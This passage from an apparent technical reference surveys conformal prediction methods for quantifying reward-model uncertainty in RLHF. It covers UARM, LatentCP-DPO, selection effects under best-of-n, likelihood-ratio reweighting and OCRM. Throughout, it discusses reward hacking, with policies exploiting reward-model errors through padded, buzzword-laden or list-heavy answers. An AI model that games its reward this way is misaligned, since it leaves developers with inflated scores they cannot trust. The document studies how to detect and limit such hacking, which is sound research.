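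Other workarounds change what the interval covers. If the labels are a gold reward model's scores, the interval covers the gold score, including any errors the gold model shares with the proxy. Another option is to infer a reward from each outcome and use it as the label. *Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) warns that this creates unwarranted certainty, because one noisy outcome is compatible with many rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a third approach, which assumes a Bradley-Terry model on feature differences and derives confidence intervals for reward differences from standard statistical theory. Unlike conformal intervals, these depend on the Bradley-Terry model being correct.

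Two papers from 2026 keep the conformal guarantee despite the missing label. One uses numerical ratings as the labels, and the other infers the rewards that could have produced the preferences.

### UARM: calibrating on ratings

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents UARM, a method whose reward model has quantile heads trained on numerical ratings. The predicted median serves as the score. Neighbouring quantiles divide the range of possible ratings into bins that should each be equally likely to contain the rating. For each calibration response, UARM finds the smallest number of bins for which the narrowest block of that many adjacent bins contains the actual rating. The conformal procedure then uses these counts to set the number of bins for new responses. The same number of bins gives a wider interval when the predicted distribution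 is more spread out.

UARM uses the interval widths to change the advantages in GRPO. GRPO computes these advantages by standardizing the scores $r_i$ with their group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In an example from the paper, the prompt is a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long answer full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66.

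UARM converts each interval's width into a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores to estimate the variance of real quality, $\sigma_s^2$, and uses the advantage

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_s}$$

Suppose the padded answer has a noise standard deviation of 10 and the other three responses in the group have 1. The average noise variance is about 26 and the variance of the scores is about 44, which leaves 18 for real quality. The padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, as intended. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the formula still uses the plain mean, which the padded answer has pulled up to 9. The weight is never negative, so UARM can shrink the positive advantage of a suspicious high-scoring response but cannot make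 it negative.

A very wide interval can stop learning for the whole group. If the padded answer's noise standard deviation were 14, the average noise variance would exceed the variance of the scores. The formula would then set $\sigma_s^2$ to almost zero, and every advantage in the group would shrink to almost zero too. The conversion from width to noise makes this more likely than it should be, because it divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645. For a Gaussian, that width is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations, so the noise variance comes out four times too large.

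Pan and colleagues prove 90% coverage assuming that the policy's responses are exchangeable with the calibration set, which in their experiments is 20% of a fixed training dataset. A policy in training writes its own responses, and GRPO keeps changing which ones are common, so the assumption fails in the setting where UARM is meant to help. A second theorem shows approximate conditional coverage as the calibration set grows, if the quantiles are accurate and each response's reward distribution has a single peak. This coverage can still fail on a set of responses whose probability shrinks to zero under the data distribution, and optimization can make such responses common.

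The reported tests do not fill this gap, because they are offline. On three datasets of rated responses, they measure how well each method predicts ratings for the half of the test set where its uncertainty is lowest. UARM had the best $R^2$ on all three: 0.543 on HelpSteer, 0.794 on UltraFeedback and 0.985 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.527, 0.770 and 0.955 for the best alternatives. This shows that the widths help identify reliable scores on ordinary data, although part of the gain may come from better point predictions. The results table omits the intervals' actual coverage. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they leave broader tests of policy training to future work and acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make the method less reliable.

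Ratings also solve only part of the missing-label problem. The interval covers the rating these raters would give, so if they overrate long answers, it will cover the inflated rating.

### LatentCP-DPO: from preferences to reward gaps

LatentCP, a method developed by Zheng and colleagues, calibrates intervals for quantities that are never observed. One of their examples is wildfire risk. Records include the number of fires in a place but not the underlying risk, and a high-risk place may have no fires in a given week. The method requires a known formula for the probability of each outcome given the hidden quantity. For preferences, the Bradley-Terry model can be that formula, with the reward gap between two responses as the hidden quantity.

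Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, apply the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the policy and the reference policy, multiplied by a constant, as the score. For pairs, the construction works as follows:

1. Train a pilot policy with DPO on part of the labelled data.
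2. On held-out pairs, calibrate prediction sets for the outcome with a small miss rate $\gamma$.
3. For a new pair, keep every reward gap under which the outcome would fall outside the prediction set with probability at most $\gamma/\alpha$.

The kept gaps include the true one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. To see why, let $R$ be the probability, given the true gap, that the outcome falls outside the set. Outcomes fall outside the set at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the time, so the average of $R$ over new pairs is at most $\gamma$. By Markov's inequality, $R$ therefore exceeds $\gamma/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

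In one experiment $\alpha$ was 0.30 and $\gamma$ was 0.04, so $\gamma/\alpha$ was 0.133. If the prediction set contains only "A wins", the method keeps the gaps that give A at least an 86.7% chance, meaning gaps of 1.87 or more. If the set contains both outcomes, it keeps every gap. For pairs, the result is therefore either a half-line or the whole line. It never limits how much better A can be, so it cannot show that a score in the right direction is too large.

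The training objective also adds some caution. Liu and colleagues choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of the kept gaps. When the prediction set contains only "A wins", the best gap for that pair is 1.87, whereas ordinary DPO would keep increasing it. When the set contains both outcomes, the best gap is zero.

The guarantee weakens if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference between the real chance of an outcome and the chance the model gives it at the true gap. The coverage theorem becomes

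$$P(\text{true gap not kept}) \le \min\left\{1,\; \alpha\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\gamma}\right)\right\}$$

If labellers click the wrong button 4% of the time, $\Delta$ can be as large as 0.04, and with the settings above the limit on the miss rate doubles from 30% to 60%. At a $\Delta$ of about 0.09, the theorem guarantees nothing. A larger $\gamma$ makes the theorem less sensitive to $\Delta$ but also weakens the condition for keeping a gap.

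Actual coverage may be much higher than the guaranteed minimum. The sets were conservative in a test where the experimenters assigned the rewards, achieving 97.5% coverage when the theorem guaranteed 70%. Coverage was 98.0% after Liu and colleagues swapped two neighbouring responses in 10% of the rankings, so this kind of mild misspecification did not reduce it.

The gains in training were small. On Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses, an 8-billion-parameter policy ranked six responses to each prompt. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the 720 possible rankings a prediction set needed to reach a given coverage, averaged over 50 coverage levels from 75% to 95%. Sets built from the LatentCP-DPO policy were 2.78% smaller than those from ordinary DPO. The policy ordered 66.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 66.5% for DPO. An adaptation of *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026), which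 weights preference pairs by a conformal estimate of how reliable the answers are, also reached 66.5%.

The sets are still uninformative in absolute terms. At about 90% coverage, they contained an average of 437 of the 720 rankings, compared with 448 for DPO. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences between two responses, the average set for both methods contained 1.66 of the two possible outcomes, so about two-thirds of the sets included both outcomes. The sets used during training were also uninformative. Even at the highest $\gamma$ tested, 0.28, only 28% of Nectar prompts had any pair of responses whose order was the same in every ranking in the set.

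Protection against noisy labels is the more convincing benefit. When Liu and colleagues flipped 20% of the HelpSteer2 training labels, DPO's test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1% between the fourth and eighth passes over the data, while LatentCP-DPO stayed near 57.4%.

This caution also creates a bias that more optimization data may not remove. The method optimizes on prompts and responses without preference labels, which are easy to collect but add no information about what people prefer. If a prediction set contains both outcomes, the objective pulls the gap for that pair towards zero, regardless of the number of unlabelled pairs. Liu and colleagues prove that for some problems, when the calibration set and miss rates are fixed, a loss remains as the unlabelled data grow. In a simulation, the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy dropped by 95% as the number of unlabelled pairs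 rose from 128 to about a million, then levelled off above zero.

LatentCP-DPO is also an offline method. Its coverage guarantee applies to pairs from the same source as the calibration pairs, but doesn't extend to the responses that the trained policy later generates.

### How best-of-n reduces coverage

Even if the missing-label problem were completely solved, the intervals would still be unsafe to use after selection. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that when people follow up only on cases with high predictions, coverage among those cases can be far below the nominal level. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug discovery example in which the prediction sets had a nominal miss rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the sets that marked a compound as active were wrong.

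The Gaussian example shows how large the effect can be for best-of-n. In this example, quality $q$ and error $e$ are independent standard normals, and the score is their sum. If the calibration set is large enough to give the exact 90% width, the interval is the score ± 1.645, which covers the true quality of 90% of ordinary responses.

The coverage of the selected response follows from the distribution of its error. Let $M$ be the maximum of n standard normals. The highest score is $\sqrt2 M$. Given a score $s$, the error is normal with mean $s/2$ and variance $1/2$, so the selected response's error is

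$$e = \frac{M+Z}{\sqrt2}$$

where $Z$ is another standard normal, independent of $M$. The interval contains the true quality when $e$ lies between −1.645 and 1.645, or equivalently when $M+Z$ lies between −2.326 and 2.326. The lower limit hardly matters, because for n = 10 or more the chance of falling below it is under 0.1%. Coverage is therefore very nearly

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(2.326-M)\right]$$

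where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. By this reference's own calculation, a nominal 90% interval covers the selected response 75% of the time for n = 10, 44% for n = 100 and 19% for n = 1,000. The table also gives the width that would restore 90%, and the width needed to cover all n candidates at once.

| n | Coverage of score ± 1.645 | Half-width for 90% coverage of the selected response | Half-width to cover all n candidates (Bonferroni) |
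| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 75% | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 44% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 19% | 3.3 | 3.9 |

In almost every miss, the true quality is below the interval. A check on randomly chosen candidates would not reveal this, because the intervals for about 900 of a prompt's 1,000 candidates still contain the true quality, but the interval for the candidate that best-of-n returns usually does not.

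Reinforcement learning also reduces coverage. Under the ideal KL-regularized policy in this example, the error is normal with mean $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and variance 1. Coverage is about 68% at 1.4 nats, 40% at 3.6 nats and 22% at 5.9 nats, close to the best-of-n figures with the same KL bounds. At 25 nats it is below 0.1%. Training runs often reach 25 nats or more, although real errors need not keep growing as they do in the Gaussian example.

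These figures assume that the reward model is as accurate on selected responses as on calibration responses. If it is less accurate on unfamiliar text, coverage could be lower still. A more accurate reward model would lose less coverage.

### Calibrating after selection

The simplest repair is to make the intervals wide enough to cover every candidate at once. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the miss rate by n. For n = 1,000, a 10% miss rate becomes 0.01%, and split conformal prediction then needs at least 9,999 calibration labels to produce intervals of finite width. The guarantee is also only an average. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) reports simulations in which Bonferroni intervals covered more often than required overall, but too rarely when selection had picked the wrong candidate, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

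Calibrating on selected examples is more efficient. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a selection rule doesn't depend on the order of the examples, the selected examples remain exchangeable with each other, so the conformal method works when it uses only the errors on those examples. Jin and Ren extend this to more complicated rules, including picking the top few of many new cases.

For best-of-n, a developer could run the same selection on every calibration prompt and label only the winner. If the prompts are exchangeable, so are the winners, and the ranking proof still applies. With 500 prompts and n = 1,000, this takes 500,000 sampled responses but only 500 labels. In the Gaussian example, the resulting half-width would be about 3.3. Using signed errors instead of absolute ones gives a narrower interval, because it also corrects for the score's overstatement of the reward. The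 interval then runs from 3.5 to 1.1 below the score, narrower than the original interval for ordinary responses.

An interval with 90% coverage at every score would keep that coverage after selection without any adjustment. In the Gaussian example, half the score ± 1.16 has this property. A developer who doesn't know the error distribution would have to estimate such an interval from responses with scores similar to the selected one's, and these are rare in ordinary data. On average, only 0.3 of 500 ordinary responses would score as high as a typical best-of-1,000 winner.

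Calibrating on labelled winners gives valid intervals only for the policy, reward model and n that produced those winners. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step, so the calibration stops being valid unless likelihood ratios can correct for the shift. The winners are also harder to label, because they often look better than they are. If the new intervals vary in width, choosing the response with the highest lower bound is a different selection rule. It favours responses whose intervals are too high or too narrow, so it needs its own calibration set.

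## Reweighting conformal intervals for a shifted policy

A developer who has labelled responses from the reference policy can still use those labels after the policy changes. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to keep the coverage guarantee by weighting each calibration error by its likelihood ratio. Their method, weighted conformal prediction, applies when the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels for each input stays the same. Here, the input is a prompt with a response, and the label is the response's true reward.

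### Counting each error by its likelihood ratio

The method weights each response by its likelihood ratio, $v(x,y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The $m$ calibration responses have weights $v_i$ and known errors, while the new response's error is unknown and treated as infinite. The method then divides all $m+1$ weights by their total. The interval's half-width is the smallest error $q$ for which the responses with error at most $q$ have normalized weights summing to at least $1-\alpha$.

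Suppose there are five calibration responses, the new response has a weight of 1, and the target coverage is 60%.

| Error | Weight | Share | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3% | 7% |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 8% | 15% |
| 1.9 | 1.1 | 18% | 33% |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 50% | 83% |
| Infinite (new response) | 1.0 | 17% | 100% |

Without weights, each response would have a share of one sixth, and the running total would pass 60% at an error of 1.9 instead of 3.0. The weighted interval is wider because the new policy favours responses like the one the reward model scored least accurately.

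If the new response had a weight of 4, its share would be 4/9, or 44%. The known errors' shares would then add up to only 56%, and the interval would be infinite. This happens whenever the new response's share exceeds $\alpha$, which for a 90% interval means that its weight is more than one ninth of the calibration weights' total.

The proof adapts the ranking argument for ordinary conformal intervals. Given all $m+1$ examples without being told which is new, the chance that example $i$ is the new one is proportional to $v_i$ rather than equal for every example. The new example's error is therefore a draw from the weighted distribution of errors, and it is at or below the $1-\alpha$ quantile of that distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Replacing the new example's unknown error with infinity can only widen the interval.

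The guarantee holds on average over the new policy's responses, which makes it more useful than one for the reference policy. If 30% of the new policy's responses are hacks, and the intervals miss the true reward for at most 10% of all responses, they miss it for at most a third of the hacks, however rare hacks were under the reference policy.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, using a linear model to predict the noise from five features. They created a shifted test set by sampling measurements with a probability that grew exponentially with a combination of two features. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted measurements on average, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. When they estimated the ratios with a classifier trained to tell calibration inputs from test inputs, coverage was 91.0%. The weighted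 intervals' coverage varied more from split to split because a few heavily weighted measurements largely determined the width.

### When the labels also shaped the policy

The proof requires the new policy to be independent of the calibration labels. That independence fails if a developer trains a reward model on some labels, optimizes a policy against it, and then uses the same labels to calibrate intervals. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. Its example is a protein engineer who fits a model to measured proteins and uses it to design a better protein.

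Their solution changes how the weights are computed. For each possible label of the new protein, and for each training example in turn:

1. Remove the training example from the data and put the new protein in its place, with the candidate label.
2. Refit the model on these data.
3. Compute how likely the design procedure would have been to propose the removed example if it had used the refitted model.
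4. Divide this by the example's probability under the original sampling distribution to get its weight.

The prediction set includes every candidate label whose error is small enough compared with the weighted errors of the other examples. Fannjiang and colleagues prove that these sets have the intended coverage for any model and any design procedure that ignores the order of the data, as long as the original distribution could have produced every design.

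With 96 training proteins and 111 candidate labels, the procedure requires fitting 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. Linear ridge regression needs only 97, because its predictions change linearly with the candidate label. For a language model, each refit would require training a new reward model and optimizing a new policy against it.

Splitting the data avoids the refitting. If the reward model and the policy are trained without the calibration labels, both are fixed with respect to those labels, and the simpler weights are valid. This also holds at every step of a reinforcement learning run, as long as nobody uses the calibration labels to change the run. Choosing a checkpoint by its performance on the calibration set would make the policy depend on those labels.

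Fannjiang and colleagues tested both approaches on protein data. The first dataset had brightness measurements for all 8,192 combinations of two amino acids at 13 positions. The design procedure sampled each sequence with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \times \text{predicted brightness})$, which is the ideal KL-regularized policy with a uniform reference policy and $\lambda = 1/\tau$. The sets for blue fluorescence had a nominal coverage of 90% and never covered more than 92.4% of designs. But under the strongest optimization, the intervals often spanned every brightness in the dataset.

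The intervals also helped show when further optimization stopped being useful. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with $\lambda$, but beyond $\lambda = 2$ a design's whole interval became less likely to lie above the brightness of one of the original proteins.

The second test used 8.6 million labelled sequences of a viral shell protein, with 10,000 held out for calibration, and a neural network to predict how well each protein packages its genetic payload. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every level of optimization, but at the highest level more than 17% of the designs had infinite intervals. Fannjiang and colleagues obtained labelled designs by randomly accepting some of 990,000 held-out sequences, with probabilities chosen so that the accepted ones followed the design distribution. The number accepted fell from several thousand at the lowest level of optimization to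 fewer than ten at the highest, so at that level the design distribution barely overlapped with the distribution of held-out sequences.

### Several rounds of labelling

Developers often collect new labels on the new policy's responses, refit the reward model and optimize again, so each round depends on all the earlier ones. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighted conformal prediction can keep its coverage guarantee for any such sequence, provided the sequence's joint probability density is known. The weight of an example is the probability that it came last, given the full set of examples but not their order. Computing it directly requires adding up the probabilities of all $(m+1)!$ possible orders of $m+1$ examples.

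Knowing how each round chose its inputs reduces the computation, but the exact weights are still impractical to compute. With 500 initial examples, the weights for the fifth round involve about 32 trillion terms (501 × 502 × 503 × 504 × 505). Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the last few rounds. Using the last two leaves about 255,000 terms, but the guarantee is no longer exact.

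The approximation worked well in small tests. In one, a neural network started with 32 training and 32 calibration proteins and chose one new protein in each of ten rounds. Coverage stayed at the target when the weights used three or four rounds, but fell below it with ordinary conformal intervals and with the one-round correction. Some of the intervals were infinite. In further experiments, limiting how far each round could move from earlier data kept the intervals finite without losing coverage. This approach is related to choosing the policy itself by a conformal rule.

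*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2023) had already used conformal prediction to direct a search. Bayesian optimization fits a probabilistic model to past measurements and picks the next input with the highest expected usefulness. In one example, a standard version starts from eight points in one corner of a square and picks its next point far from all of them. The conformal version steers the search towards inputs where the weighted prediction sets are valid. The allowed miss rate $\alpha$ controls how far from the existing points the search can move, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the standard method.

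In many of Stanton and colleagues' tests, this significantly improved coverage at the chosen points without slowing the search. They acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold once the data come from the search itself, a gap that the multi-round theorem addresses. Conformal sets mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so Stanton and colleagues combine the sets with a Bayesian model to separate the two.

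Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no likelihood ratios. It widens the intervals when too many earlier ones have missed the true value and narrows them when too few have. The guarantee applies to the miss rate over a long run, so it gives little assurance about any particular response. Prinster and colleagues used the method as a baseline over 70 rounds in which a model selected the next examples to label, and the intervals' coverage fell below the target.

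Adaptive conformal inference would also need fresh labels throughout a language model's training, because nobody can tell whether an interval contains the true reward without knowing that reward. If the policy learned a new hack, the intervals would stay too narrow until people had labelled enough examples of it. A developer who can label the policy's current responses could also use those labels to improve the reward model.

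### What reweighting costs for best-of-n

Reweighting uses old labels inefficiently, because the few calibration responses that resemble the new policy's carry most of the weight. A common formula for the effective number of labels is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2} \approx \frac{m}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[v^2]}$$

The approximation holds for large calibration sets because the average weight under the reference policy is 1. The effective sample size is $m$ when all weights are equal and about 1 when a single weight dominates. Tibshirani and colleagues found that unweighted intervals had almost the same spread in coverage as the weighted ones when their number of calibration points equaled the effective sample size.

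Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that this cost is not specific to one method. For any shift and any rule that sets a threshold from the calibration labels, there is some error distribution for which coverage typically differs from its target by an amount proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[v^2]\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m}}$$

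The weights for best-of-n follow from the selection rule. Suppose a response scores higher than a fraction $F$ of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. It is selected if the other $n-1$ draws all score lower, which has probability $F^{n-1}$. Since it could be any of the $n$ draws, its likelihood ratio is $v = nF^{n-1}$. A developer can estimate $F$ without labels by sampling more responses and scoring them.

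The rest of the calculation is this reference's own. Among the reference policy's responses, $F$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[v^2] = \int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1}$$

and $m$ labels are worth $m(2n-1)/n^2$.

| n | 1,000 labels are worth | Share of 90% intervals that are infinite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 190 | 0% |
| 100 | 20 | about 5% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 89% |

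To see where the last column comes from, suppose the 1,000 calibration weights sum to their expected total, 1,000. A 90% interval is then infinite if the new response's weight exceeds 111. For n = 1,000, the winner's weight is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1,000, so it exceeds 111 about 89% of the time. For n = 100, no weight can exceed 100, but the calibration weights sometimes sum to much less than 1,000, which lowers the threshold and makes about 5% of intervals infinite. Variation in the sum barely changes the figure for n = 1,000.

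The finite intervals at n = 1,000 may be unreliable. Infinite intervals always contain the true reward, so they supply 89 of the 90 percentage points of coverage despite being uninformative. The guarantee would still hold if the finite intervals missed the true reward about 90% of the time.

Pournaderi derives a guarantee that at least 95% of calibration sets give at least 95% coverage, which is stricter than a guarantee about average coverage over calibration sets. By one of the bounds, this takes about 1,100 labels if no likelihood ratio exceeds 4; with fewer, the interval has to be infinite. The number of labels needed is proportional to the largest ratio, which is n for best-of-n, so best-of-100 needs about 27,500, compared with 275 if the developer labels the winning responses directly.

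Pournaderi also gives a sharper bound, which replaces the largest ratio with an average over the part of the test distribution where the ratio is highest. This helps greatly when a shift affects only a small group. In one example, where a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the data to 1%, the largest ratio is 21 but $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[v^2]$ is only 1.2, so 1,000 labels still give an effective sample size above 800. The sharper bound helps less with best-of-n, which changes the whole distribution, and best-of-100 still requires about 21,000 labels.

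### What reweighting costs for any policy

The KL divergence limits how much the labels can be worth for any policy, including one trained by reinforcement learning. The proof, also this reference's own calculation, takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[v^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e^{\log v}] \ge e^{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log v]} = e^{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first step holds because averaging over the reference policy's responses with weights $v$ is the same as averaging over the new policy's responses. The inequality holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). The effective sample size of $m$ labels is therefore at most $m\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$.

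Reinforcement learning often goes far beyond the range where this leaves anything useful. Zhai and colleagues saw overoptimized responses between 50 and 100 nats. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) plots some of its training runs on a scale extending to 80 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | Where it occurs | Most that 1,000 labels can be worth | Labels needed to be worth 100 |
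| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | Best-of-10 | 250 | at least 400 |
| 3.6 | Best-of-100 | 27 | at least 3,700 |
| 10 | Best-of-60,000, in Gao and colleagues' experiment | 0.05 | at least 2.2 million |
| 50 | PPO, in Zhai and colleagues' experiment | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | at least 5 × 10²³ |
| 80 | Top of Ackermann and colleagues' scale | 2 × 10⁻³² | at least 6 × 10³⁶ |

A value far below 1 means that the calibration set almost certainly contains too few responses like the new policy's to set an interval width. At 50 nats, the log weight of a new response averages 50, which corresponds to a weight of about 5 × 10²¹. The weights of 1,000 calibration responses sum to 1,000 on average, so almost every interval is infinite unless the weights vary enormously between the new policy's responses.

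Reweighting 1,000 labels can give an effective sample size of at least 100 only if the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2.3 nats, and even that may not be enough. In the Gaussian example, the effective sample size under the ideal KL-regularized policy is $1{,}000\,e^{-2\mathrm{KL}}$, which is about 10 at 2.3 nats.

A policy can easily reach such distances on long responses. If it differs from the reference policy by an average of only 0.1 nats per token, it is 20 nats away on a 200-token answer. At that distance, a calibration set would need almost 500 million labels to have an effective sample size of one.

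### What else has to hold

Reweighting requires the relation between a response and its true reward to stay the same. If new labellers have different standards, or users grow tired of a style they first liked, the old labels describe the wrong reward, and no likelihood ratio corrects this. A change in the mix of prompts is easier to handle, because the weights can include a ratio for the prompts.

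The developer also needs the probability of each response under both policies. These probabilities are easy to compute for models that the developer runs, but preference datasets often contain text from people or from models that are no longer available. The probabilities also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, and an interval is valid only for the distribution that its weights describe. Ackermann and colleagues, for example, sampled their training pairs at a temperature of 1.0, generated responses during reinforcement learning at 0.7 and evaluated the policies at 0.01.

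Overlap holds if the developer samples from the full distribution, because a language model's output layer gives every token some probability and so every ratio is finite. Common sampling methods can break overlap by setting the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. If the reference policy could never have produced a response, that response's ratio is undefined and the guarantee does not apply.

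Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, prove that when the ratios are estimated, guaranteed coverage falls by at most half of the average absolute error in the weights, extending an earlier result by Lei and Candès. This bound can be loose. If a developer set all the weights for best-of-10 to 1, the bound would allow a loss of up to 70 percentage points, so a nominal 90% interval would be guaranteed only 20% coverage. Its actual coverage in the Gaussian example is 75%.

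Taufiq and colleagues also suggest a way to make the ratios less extreme. They study systems that choose an action for each user, and they predict the outcome under a new policy before knowing which action it will take. Their weights are ratios of each outcome's probability under the new and old policies, with both probabilities averaged over actions. For a language model, the action would be the response and the outcome its true reward. Two policies may write very different text but earn similar rewards, so the ratio of reward probabilities can be far closer to 1 than the ratio of response probabilities.

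But computing these weights requires a model of the true reward for each response, including responses that only the new policy writes. A reward model that overrates those responses would give wrong weights in the cases that matter. The interval would also be the same for every response the policy writes to a given prompt, so it could not help choose between two of them.

### Refitting the reward model with the same ratios

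Likelihood ratios can also change the reward model itself. Ackermann and colleagues start from the observation that a reward model fitted to the reference policy's responses makes its best compromise there. If the network cannot represent the true reward exactly, a different compromise would suit the new policy better, even with unlimited data. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), looks for this second compromise without new labels:

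1. Train a reward model on comparisons between pairs of the reference policy's responses, and optimize a policy against it with PPO for 100,000 samples.
2. Give each comparison a weight equal to the product of its two responses' likelihood ratios, now comparing the current policy with the reference policy.
3. Refit the reward model to the weighted comparisons.
4. Continue training the policy against the refitted model, with the KL penalty now measuring distance from the current policy instead of the original one.
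5. Repeat from step 2.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that the refitted model's loss on the new policy's responses approaches the best achievable loss as the number of comparisons grows. The error bound is proportional to the largest weight, and weights are more extreme for pairs than for single responses. Applying Jensen's inequality to both responses shows that $N$ comparisons are worth at most $N\,e^{-2\mathrm{KL}}$ comparisons, again by this reference's own calculation. Ackermann and colleagues' 278,496 comparisons are therefore worth less than one once the KL exceeds 6.3 nats.

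Raw weights worked well in a toy problem where the policy chose a point in a square and the initial policy already covered most of it. The policy improved and then got worse when trained with an ordinary reward model, but came close to the best possible reward with three stages of reweighting. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues had to flatten the weights. They divided the new distribution by a mixture of 90% of the old distribution and 10% of the new one, which limits a weight to 10, and then raised the result to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is therefore 1.002, and a pair that the new policy makes 10⁴³ times less likely still gets a weight of about 0.9.

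The results were still clearly better than those of standard training. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the comparisons and measured how often each policy's responses beat a reference answer.

| Task and policy | PPO (GRPO for the 6.9-billion model) | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
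| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. The large gain for the 2.8-billion-parameter model partly reflects a poor PPO run, since DPO reached 64.8% with the same model. OCRM also improved on PPO without the gold reward model. When GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the data and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three stages of OCRM. Refitting added little training time, raising it from 549 to 653 minutes for the smallest model.

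Much of the gain came from moving the reference point of the KL penalty. In a single-run comparison on summaries, PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method did.

It is unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from the likelihood ratios. The flattened weights are close to equal, and the published comparisons do not include a reward model refitted with equal weights. A refitted model may make different chance errors from the first one, so the policy can no longer exploit the errors it has found. Ensembles got the same kind of benefit from separate training runs. Refitting with equal weights and a new random seed would test this explanation.

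## Detecting when outputs have left the reliable region

Likelihood ratios can correct calibration data for a modest shift, but after 50 nats of optimization there is almost no relevant data left to reweight. A developer may still want a warning that the scores have become unreliable. Researchers have built many detectors for this purpose. Some detect changes in the policy's distribution of responses, and others flag individual responses that are unlike the training data. But a developer most needs to know whether the reward model has become wrong, and that requires some information about true quality.

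### Change, novelty and error

Suppose the preference data consist of ordinary English answers, 8% of which contain lists. Four invented cases show how the three questions come apart.

| Case | Has the distribution changed? | Is the response unusual? | Is the reward model wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The policy switches from American to British spelling | Yes | No | No |
| The reference policy writes a rare but good poem in Welsh, and its score is right | No | Yes | No |
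| The policy turns every answer into a list, and the reward model overrates lists | Yes | No | Yes |
| The reference policy invents a citation in an ordinary-looking answer | No | No | Yes |

A detector for distribution shift would flag the spelling but miss the invented citation. A detector for unusual responses would reject the poem but accept the lists, because each list resembles the 8% of training answers that contain one. Ensemble disagreement and novelty measures based on prediction error can fail in the same way.

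Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a small network to classify clean handwritten digits and tested it on digits distorted in several ways. Moving the digit within the frame was the only distortion that consistently harmed accuracy, though it looks like the mildest to a person.

### KL divergence from the reference policy

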